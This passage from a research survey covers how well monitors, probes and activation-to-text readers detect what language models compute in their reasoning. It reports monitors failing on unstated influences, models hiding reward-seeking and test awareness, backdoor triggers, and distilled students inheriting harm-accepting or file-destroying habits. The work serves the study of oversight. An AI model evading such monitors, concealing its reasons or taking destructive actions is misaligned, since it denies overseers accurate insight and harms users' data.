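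Predictions of a quantity can go wrong in the same way. In one task, readers estimate how uncertain the target is partway through a trace, measured as the entropy of its answer probabilities. The attention probe's R² was 0.42 on familiar questions, but its median R² on four new datasets was −0.88. On one of these, the target was almost always certain, so the true values were nearly all close to zero and varied little. Even a small constant error can then make R² very low, because R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and every prediction is exactly 0.2 too high, R² is −3, even though the predictions rank the cases perfectly.

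Threshold failures are just as common outside the study of traces. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that check texts for breaches of written rules. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.908 but an F1 of only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 to 0.804.

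They also built a probe and tested it on eleven datasets, each time deriving the probe's direction from the other ten. The average AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the probe had examples from the same dataset. But when they used a threshold set on another domain, the false alarm rate rose to between 77 and 94 percent. The probe did little or no better than chance when they left out a whole group of datasets and tested on that group, with an AUC of 0.55 for the safety datasets and 0.48 for the compliance datasets.

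In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes for harmful requests had an AUC of at least 0.996 on the kind of data used to train them, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on a new set. Choosing a new threshold on matched pairs did not fix the problem and still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33.

### What a good AUC can hide

The deference task also shows that a high AUC doesn't establish what a reader has detected. The classifier that used only the target's uncertainty did about as well on this task as the best readers, and Ivanova and colleagues report its AUC of 0.83 as a result on unfamiliar data. This is partly because the negative examples come from stories where the user's opinion raised agreement by less than 5 percentage points, so a reader can do well by separating open questions from settled ones.

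To show that it detects more than uncertainty, a reader would have to distinguish deferential traces from equally uncertain non-deferential ones. The uncertainty baseline could also help explain the collapse on the sarcasm questions. If uncertainty still predicts deference there, the traces still contained a useful signal, and the readers that failed either missed it or had the wrong threshold.

Sadhu and colleagues used a more direct control. They deleted the rule their detectors were supposed to apply, or replaced it with a different one. Detection accuracy stayed the same, so the detectors were evidently reacting to the described scenario. A similar check on the train question would be to give a reader traces from prompts with no professor and see whether it still reports deference to one.

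### Newer monitors and other targets

GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and its prompts may not have been the best possible. A later version of the testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, gave frontier monitors optimised prompts and tested human reviewers, but both often did no better than chance. An early version with five tasks, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, had favoured classifiers trained on task-specific data. In the later comparison, these classifiers, the monitors and a language-model agent with interpretability tools each did best on different tasks. An ensemble of all the methods, selected on familiar data and scored on unfamiliar data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks, although the reviewers' scores were low.

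The OwlSight study included a newer prompted model, Qwen3.8-Flash, but no one seems to have published results on these tasks for the strongest models of late 2026.

The gap between probes and monitors is smaller on a more practical question. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave readers partial traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and asked them to predict whether the model's response to a harmful request would be unsafe. Across three benchmarks, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) of 69 to 74 percent, and the better of two prompted monitors reached 64 to 68 percent.

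They then trained the target to include more information about its outputs in its traces. This raised the balanced accuracy of all three readers on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the better monitor's accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent, above the probe's 71 percent before the training. A developer who controls the target can therefore make its traces easier to read instead of building a better reader.

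### Matching the reader to the situation

A prompted monitor is the only one of these readers that can be used on a closed model with visible traces and no labelled behaviour. It is a reasonable choice when the trace states or clearly implies the behaviour. It can also compare a trace with what a language model would typically produce for that prompt, and GPT-5.2 did well at recognising traces that were unusually long for their prompt.

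A prompted monitor is a poor choice for influences that the target doesn't mention. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) identified prompt features that systematically influenced about a fifth or more of the relevant traces, but the traces almost never acknowledged the influence. Before relying on a monitor, it helps to run it on a few dozen traces and check how often it outputs "yes". If the share is close to 0 or 100 percent and the behaviour is neither very rare nor nearly universal, the monitor isn't usable in that form.

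Anyone with a few hundred labelled traces should probably train a word-frequency model first. It needs no access to the target's internals and very little computing power, and its weights show which words it uses. A more demanding reader is worth using only if it performs better, and it may not. In the eleven-dataset test by Sadhu and colleagues, a word-frequency model had the same average AUC as the probe. Its main weakness is that it does worse when the vocabulary changes, which may be why its performance dropped so much on the professor's hint.

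Probes require both labels and activations, so they mainly suit developers and people who work with open models. They have an advantage in predicting what the target is about to do. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of two large open models revealed the final answer far earlier in the trace than a monitor could identify it, especially on easy questions. Probes also work when there is no trace to read. Ferreira and colleagues included targets that reason in hidden states instead of words, and a probe on the answer's tokens was the most consistent reader across all their targets.

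Labels are still needed even when activations are available. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, could not reliably recognise deference. In tests by Anthropic, tools for reading activations didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict how a change to the prompt would affect the target.

If the questions are likely to change, the most useful precaution is to label a small sample of the new kind. With about 50 examples of each class, taken from as many different prompts as possible, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the AUC has not fallen much, the developer can use the same sample to reset the threshold. Without labels, a developer who knows roughly how common the behaviour is can set the threshold so that the reader answers yes at that rate.

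If the AUC has dropped, the reader needs new training data, and variety may matter more than similarity to the test data. At predicting when the target will stop, the word-frequency model and the sparse-autoencoder probe did better on mathematics puzzles after training on a mixture of other subjects than after training on mathematics. Even a modest change in the data can make retraining necessary. When Ferreira and colleagues tested their readers on another dataset in the same subject, performance largely held up in mathematics but declined on common-sense questions.

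## Readers that translate a model's activations into words

A probe returns one number for one property, and someone has to choose that property and label examples of it beforehand. A developer who doesn't know why the target answered C on the train question won't know which property to choose. Two newer kinds of reader turn activations into sentences, so they can in principle report something nobody thought to look for. But a paragraph they produce contains many claims, and any of them can be false.

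### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the target that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. To ask about three tokens, someone runs the target, copies its activations at those tokens from, say, layer 18, and writes a prompt with the words "Layer 18", three placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds one copied vector v to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder, early in the network:

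h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

Training requires activations for which the right answer is known. *Activation Oracles* uses about a million examples of three kinds. Some come from conversations in which the target was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about that behaviour. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the words just before or after them, so any text can supply the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a target with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

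When trained on 400,000 examples, oracles that saw all three sources did better on most tests than oracles that saw no word-prediction examples, and oracles trained on the full million did best. However, none of the labels comes from an experiment on what caused an answer, so the question of whether the target deferred to the professor is well outside an oracle's training. Oracles also often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence because they weren't trained to express doubt.

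The wording of the question can also affect an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names. Such errors are hard to spot because the question gives clues to what kind of answer would sound right.

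### Natural language autoencoders

The autoencoders in the same paper work without a question. Each consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. This test doesn't require anyone to know the right description in advance.

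The verbaliser receives a prompt to describe a vector, and the software replaces one special token in that prompt with the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a prediction of the original activation.

Without further training, the verbaliser produces nonsense, because the target never received its own middle-layer activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They show each shortened text to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its replies are guesses. They train the verbaliser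 to produce the guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess.

Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions z of the same activation h, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector ĥ(z). The reward is

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

and training makes the descriptions that earn more than the others more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions.

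The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always returns h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

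These readers take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of an 8,000-token trace would produce about 4 million tokens. In practice, people have to choose which parts of a long trace to look at.

### Good reconstruction from false statements

The reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true. Suppose the reconstructor has learned to associate the words "Swiss railway law" with activations that encode deference to an expert. A verbaliser that writes those words whenever the target defers will get a high reward because the two models use the phrase consistently, even though the train question involves neither Switzerland nor the law.

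Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information doesn't depend much on the exact wording. But these changes preserve the meaning of the descriptions, so a false statement that the two models use consistently would pass this test.

The descriptions often contain false statements. The same researchers ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into claims and check them against the text. The text supported 64 percent of claims about its theme, 28 percent of claims about a named person or thing, and 24 percent of claims about a specific detail. In a typical error, the text mentions a dynasty and the description names a particular king. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly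 the same during training.

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much these statements depend on the guesses in the warm start. They used Anthropic's code with a small target, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only what Claude wrote. In the mildest version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning updates. When they had Claude work praise of Carthage into the guesses instead, 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 updates and 0.6 percent after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that other words could use.

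In the main experiment, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. They then compared the resulting autoencoder with a normal one on 1,000 new texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, whether or not it is convincing.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
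| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false guesses reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, so their FVE was nearly the same, even though 99.3 percent of the former's claims were implausible. The normal autoencoder also lost about two thirds of its plausibility while its reconstruction improved. Using FVE to decide when to stop training would therefore give less truthful descriptions.

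A few true words in each description may account for most of the high FVE. The final paragraph of a description is about the last token, and Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when instructed to write falsehoods. For an advertisement that broke off at the word "wheat", it invented a list of seven grains but named "wheat" as the last word. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on the final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 updates. Much of the score may therefore reflect the last word and what could follow it, which anyone with the text can see. But the verbaliser might have learned to put other information into that paragraph, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the score comes from the last word.

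The exact rates depend on the judge. A more lenient judge would give more credit to partly true claims, such as those that quote the right fragment but predict the wrong continuation. Qwen2.5-7B is also small and dated, and Zhang and Turner used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard recipe. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The targets and judges were different, but this also suggests that FVE is a poor predictor of whether claims are true.

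### More useful and less supported

A description can contain many false claims and still help predict something. Lek, Xia and colleagues measured usefulness and truth separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and also tested four that Anthropic had released.

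To measure usefulness, they gave a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a description without the text behind it. The judge had to answer questions about the text's topic, mood or grammar, pick the true continuation from ten candidates, and predict whether the target model would answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification. To measure truth, they also gave the judge the text and had it mark each of the description's claims as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

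With Anthropic's four autoencoders, the judge answered 79 to 86 percent of the questions about the text correctly and picked the right continuation 97 to 99 percent of the time. Yet 76 to 93 percent of the claims had no support in the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, 92.6 percent of claims were unsupported and about 7 percent were supported. Zhang and Turner found a similar share, 7.6 percent, supported when they used a different judge and their own autoencoder for the same target model.

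Both quantities rose as Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders. To check that the descriptions conveyed more than a general topic, they used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers to the same question, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability the judge gave to the right answer when it had the matching description by the probability it gave when it had the other text's description. The logarithm of that ratio rose from 0.6 to 1.1 at the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. A value of 1.2 means the judge gave the right answer about 3.3 times as much probability with the matching description as with the other one.

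Most of that increase came from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading. The benefit of a matching description over none grew less, from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. Since the judge was at chance without a description, its typical probability of the right answer with a matching one rose from 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82. The descriptions became more informative, but the headline ratio exaggerates how much a user gains.

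It is less clear why claims lose support at the same time. Within each run, FVE had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.96 with a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects. Any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate strongly, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims. The rise in unsupported claims conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's finding of a flat error rate, perhaps because the targets, training and judges were different.

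### A blind spot in the reward, and Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues also found that a true and informative statement can leave the reward unchanged. Their example has two dimensions and four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The reconstructor must return one vector of length 1. If it has no description and guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation is right, 4 when it is left, and 2 when it is up or down, which averages to 2. If the verbaliser truthfully writes "horizontal", that rules out half the possibilities. But when the reconstructor guesses "right" again, its error is either 0 or 4, which still averages to 2, so the description does not increase the reward.

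In general, if μ(z) is the average of all the activations that a description z could refer to, the smallest average error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

Only the average matters. The average is zero both for all four directions and for the horizontal pair, so the reward is the same.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the description. Suppose the true activation is "right", the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 along each axis. Without a description, "right" has a probability of 51 percent and "up" 44 percent, so the best estimate lies between them, with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", which raises the probability of "right" to 96 percent and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

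Flow-NLA's reward sums the errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. This total approximates how probable the activation is given the description. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" gains about ln 2, and halving the number of equally likely possibilities raises the log-probability by exactly that amount.

The next table compares the two rewards, using the checkpoint with the best average usefulness from late in each run.

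| Target and reward | Questions about the text | Target's response type (macro-F1) | Claims without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, point reconstruction | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, point reconstruction | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
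| Apertus-v1.5-8B, point reconstruction | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduces unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points with little loss of usefulness, apart from a 4-point drop in predicting Apertus's type of response. Ordinary training makes unsupported claims more common than they were at the warm start, and Flow-NLA mostly prevents this rise. The descriptions are still unreliable, because at least six claims in ten have no support in the text.

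It is also uncertain whether the blind spot caused the false claims. The example shows that the blind spot exists, but nobody has measured how often true statements go unrewarded in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Flow-NLA also starts its reconstructor differently and scores descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, and either change could have contributed to its results. The new reward still doesn't check descriptions against the text.

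### Can false details carry a correct theme?

One response to these error rates is that nobody should read the descriptions literally. Anthropic advises users to look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to confirm findings with independent methods. On this view, a description that names the wrong king can still correctly indicate that the text is about a royal dynasty.

False claims in a description can still carry information about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were at least related to the text. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened reconstruction most, but removing false claims on the right topic worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. The effect was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell,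 and the description offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a person could still infer that the text has just revealed someone's real name. Even the autoencoder that started from false guesses described a passage on resistance exercises as a book about exercise for rehabilitation.

The reply has limits, however. In Anthropic's own test, about a third of even the claims about the theme were unsupported. Someone with a reasoning trace also usually knows its theme already. The train trace, for example, is clearly about a timetable. The open question is whether the target used the professor's suggestion, and the descriptions are wrong most often about specific claims of this kind.

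When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were somewhat more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, so the ten descriptions are not independent, and the verbaliser could repeat the same mistake in several of them.

### Unsupported by the text is not the same as unfaithful

All of these error rates come from comparing descriptions with the text the target had received, but a faithful description has to be true of what the target computes. A description can be faithful even when the text doesn't support it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to Russian well before the response began, in one case before the prompt had mentioned vodka. A judge that compared these descriptions with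 the English text would have marked the references to Russian as unsupported. Yet the references led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A description can also state the topic of a text correctly when the target doesn't use that information.

Lek and colleagues partly allow for this by not scoring predictions of future text or claims about hidden computation. Their rates therefore cover only claims that a text can confirm or refute, and don't directly measure accuracy on the claims that matter most for interpreting a model. A verbaliser that invents quotations is probably no more careful about hidden reasoning, which is hard to check. The verbaliser is also a language model with its own knowledge, which it could use to infer something likely that the activation doesn't encode.

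One way to test claims about the computation is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two resulting vectors. They then added this difference to the target's activation at the line break:

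h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding a vector for "mouse" may simply make the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a system message indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and applied the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The edit named no number, so it must have affected something earlier in the decision.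 This is good evidence that the description captured a cause, but only for an artificial prompt, and the behaviour was so fragile that it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### From ordinary text to reasoning traces

The error rates for claims, Zhang and Turner's experiments, and nearly all of Lek and colleagues' tests are based on ordinary text, such as web pages. The main exception is a set of 248 chat conversations, where the activation comes from the first token of the target's response. None of these studies measures how often a description is true when the activation comes from the middle of a reasoning trace. The training data is also mostly ordinary text (about 95 percent for the Claude autoencoders, with the rest from conversations with earlier Claude models). Reasoning traces are therefore partly out of distribution, and the error rate on them could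 well be higher.

The most systematic evidence from a model's own responses concerns whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each response into descriptions, and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, which they took as the background rate. The rate exceeded 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

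Nobody can observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they shifted the model's activations towards those for a prompt announcing a test, and fell when they shifted them the other way. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations. These checks support comparisons between groups of responses, but they don't show that any single description is true. A rate of 20 percent also doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

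In one of the 16 evaluations, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's written text showed suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions of its activations did. Sampling explains part of this, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the remark failed to mention it, so someone who read only the descriptions would have missed some suspicions that the model had stated in writing.

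The case for activation readers has nevertheless become stronger as traces have become less informative. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work with a horizon of 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. Another is that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

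A monitor can be useful even if it gets some details wrong, as long as false claims about misconduct are rare enough that it can pass suspicious cases to a person or a slower method. Anthropic used autoencoders in roughly this way in its pre-release audits. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a code tool rigged to return 492 and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influences through the network supported this. Explaining a particular answer, such as C on the train question, requires more accuracy, so a developer would need the same kind of confirmation, especially since these tools have so far not improved predictions of how a changed prompt would change an answer.

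## What a distilled student inherits, and how data and budget limit it

Outsiders can't use activation readers on a closed model, but if its traces are visible, they can train a student on them and study the student instead. They have full access to the student's weights and activations, and they can run it on thousands of altered prompts at little cost.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* also proposes repeating the distillation with part of the data left out to see which behaviour changes. If a student trained on all the target's traces defers to professors, but one trained without the traces from hinted prompts doesn't, that would suggest the first student learned the habit from the hinted traces. The experiment is practical because imitating a model that has been through reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did.

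Neither use works if the student is too unlike its teacher. Stanton and colleagues (2021) reported that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without matching its predictions. Researchers have since planted known properties in teachers and measured which ones the students inherit.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

The two forms of distillation, on the teacher's text and on its next-token probabilities, minimise different losses. Let T(v) and S(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v after the same preceding text. Training on text minimises

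L_text = −Σₜ ln S(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t. Training on probabilities usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

L_prob = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v) ln [T(v) / S(v)].

Averaged over everything the teacher might write, L_text equals L_prob plus a term that the student can't affect, so both losses would favour the same student if data were unlimited. With limited data, the teacher's probabilities contain much more information than its text, which is usually all that outsiders get. Suppose that at some point the teacher would continue with "C" 80 percent of the time and with "B" otherwise. A sampled trace contains only one of the letters at that point, so estimating the split takes many traces, while the probabilities give it directly.

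In a third version, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, use this version with the two models swapped in the divergence:

L_reverse = Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) ln [S(v) / T(v)].

This loss penalizes omissions less. If the student gives "C" a probability of 0.99 and "B" 0.01, the usual divergence at that position is 0.43 and the reversed one is 0.18. As the student's probability for "B" approaches zero, the usual divergence grows without limit, but the reversed one never exceeds 0.23. A student trained this way can drop the teacher's less common answers with little penalty, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to study those answers.

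### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusals

Mansurov and colleagues compared text and probabilities using teachers with one of two hidden properties. Some teachers had trained on questions from a science benchmark. Others had learned to refuse any prompt containing a trigger. The trigger was "BadMagic", the number 86465, the number 19152 or a set of common words, and these teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of prompts that contained it.

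The students then trained on 3,000 examples unrelated to either property, which were questions from the public Dolly collection or sequences of numbers. They learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities. The table gives averages over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families.

| | Before | Numbers, text | Dolly, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
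| Accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science) | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Refusals of triggered prompts | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |

Students trained on a teacher's text picked up some of its benchmark knowledge but none of its triggered refusals. The evidence from GPQA is weak because most students were trained only once and the test set has only 198 questions, which gives each student's score a standard error of about 3 points, nearly as large as most of the gains. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions and gives clearer results. The smallest student's score rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent after training only on number sequences from a teacher trained on the benchmark. When the number sequences came from a teacher without that training, the score fell from 50.0 to 47.4 percent.

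A student may inherit only a fraction of what its teacher knows. One Qwen teacher improved from 24.2 to 56.6 percent on GPQA after training on a set that includes the test questions. A student of the same size reached only 27.3 percent when trained on the teacher's Dolly text and 29.8 percent when trained on the teacher's probabilities, so its scores would be a very poor estimate of how much the teacher knew.

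Refusals transferred much more readily through the teacher's probabilities. With the common-word trigger and Dolly questions, one Gemma student refused 85.5 percent of triggered prompts. Trigger words such as "name" and "many" also appear in Dolly, so the teacher's probabilities on those questions may have partly revealed the policy. But refusals also rose from about 3 percent before distillation to about 22 percent with the other three triggers, which are unlikely to appear in ordinary questions.

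The students that refused did so in their own words. None of them produced the teacher's fixed refusal sentence, so anyone who searched their responses for it would have concluded that nothing had transferred from the teacher.

### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

The number sequences come from earlier work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that a teacher could pass a preference, such as a liking for owls, to a student through numbers with no apparent connection to owls. They called this subliminal learning. The transfer worked mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same base model.

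A short calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that reduces its squared distance from the teacher's outputs takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The part of this step in the direction of Δ has the sign of

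Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So, to first order, a small step on any input, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them no further away. A student that starts from a different network has a different J, and the product can then be negative.

The calculation also suggests why triggered refusals are hard to pass on. Without the trigger, the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs are almost the same as before, so JΔ is close to zero there and the student barely changes. Benchmark training, by contrast, changes the outputs on many inputs. The calculation is only a rough guide to real training, where the changes are large and the student may see only sampled tokens.

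A student doesn't always need to share its teacher's starting weights, however. In Mansurov and colleagues' work, the smallest Qwen student learned from numbers generated by a larger Qwen model, whose weights it couldn't have shared. Traits can also pass between model families when the training data is ordinary language.

### Attitudes in correct answers to science questions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one to avoid it. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained students from other base models on the correct answers. None of the data contained harmful requests or refusals.

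The students were tested on scenarios in which an agent must choose between pursuing its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version or source | Harm-avoiding version or source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teachers | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
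| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B students, divergence tokens left out | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B students, divergence tokens left out | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |

Most of the gap between the teachers thus reappeared in students with different starting weights. Divergence tokens, in the last two rows, are tokens that the teacher that wrote the answer would choose and the other teacher would not. They make up about 2 percent of the text and are often ordinary words, such as "rather" and "hold", so a person reading the answers would have been unlikely to notice the difference. Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap considerably, but leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't.

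When another model paraphrased the answers before training, the gap varied but never disappeared. It was smaller, at 7 to 9 points, when the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them.

With teachers based on a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed from one another, and two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests showed no consistent effect of the source. The students had therefore picked up a tendency in one kind of decision, which does not show how safe the teacher is in general.

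### Destructive habits in filtered agent data

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether deleting every example of a bad habit from the training data stops a student from inheriting it. Their teacher was a Llama model trained to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained students on the rest.

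On 100 ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model. Some of this increase came from the format of the data, which taught the students to act at once. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, did so 6.9 percent of the time. In a second test, where agents could investigate first and their actions had consequences, 33.9 percent of the students' episodes ended with something destroyed, compared with 6.4 percent for the untrained model and 11.2 percent for the control.

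Scores varied widely between training runs. The three students behind the 35.5 percent average scored 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. A language model checked the filtered data and found one remaining destructive plan. Without that plan, the lowest score rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. The plan's content can hardly explain an increase. Anyone who follows Redwood Research's suggestion to leave out part of the data would need several training runs for each version to tell a real effect from this variation.

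It is unclear what passed the habit to the student. The filter removed between 39 and 84 percent of the teacher's plans and left some prompts with none, so the selection of surviving prompts could itself contain a signal that checking the plans one at a time wouldn't reveal.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this behavior, which matches the refusal results, but the teacher had learned the rule only weakly.

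### Does the reasoning transfer?

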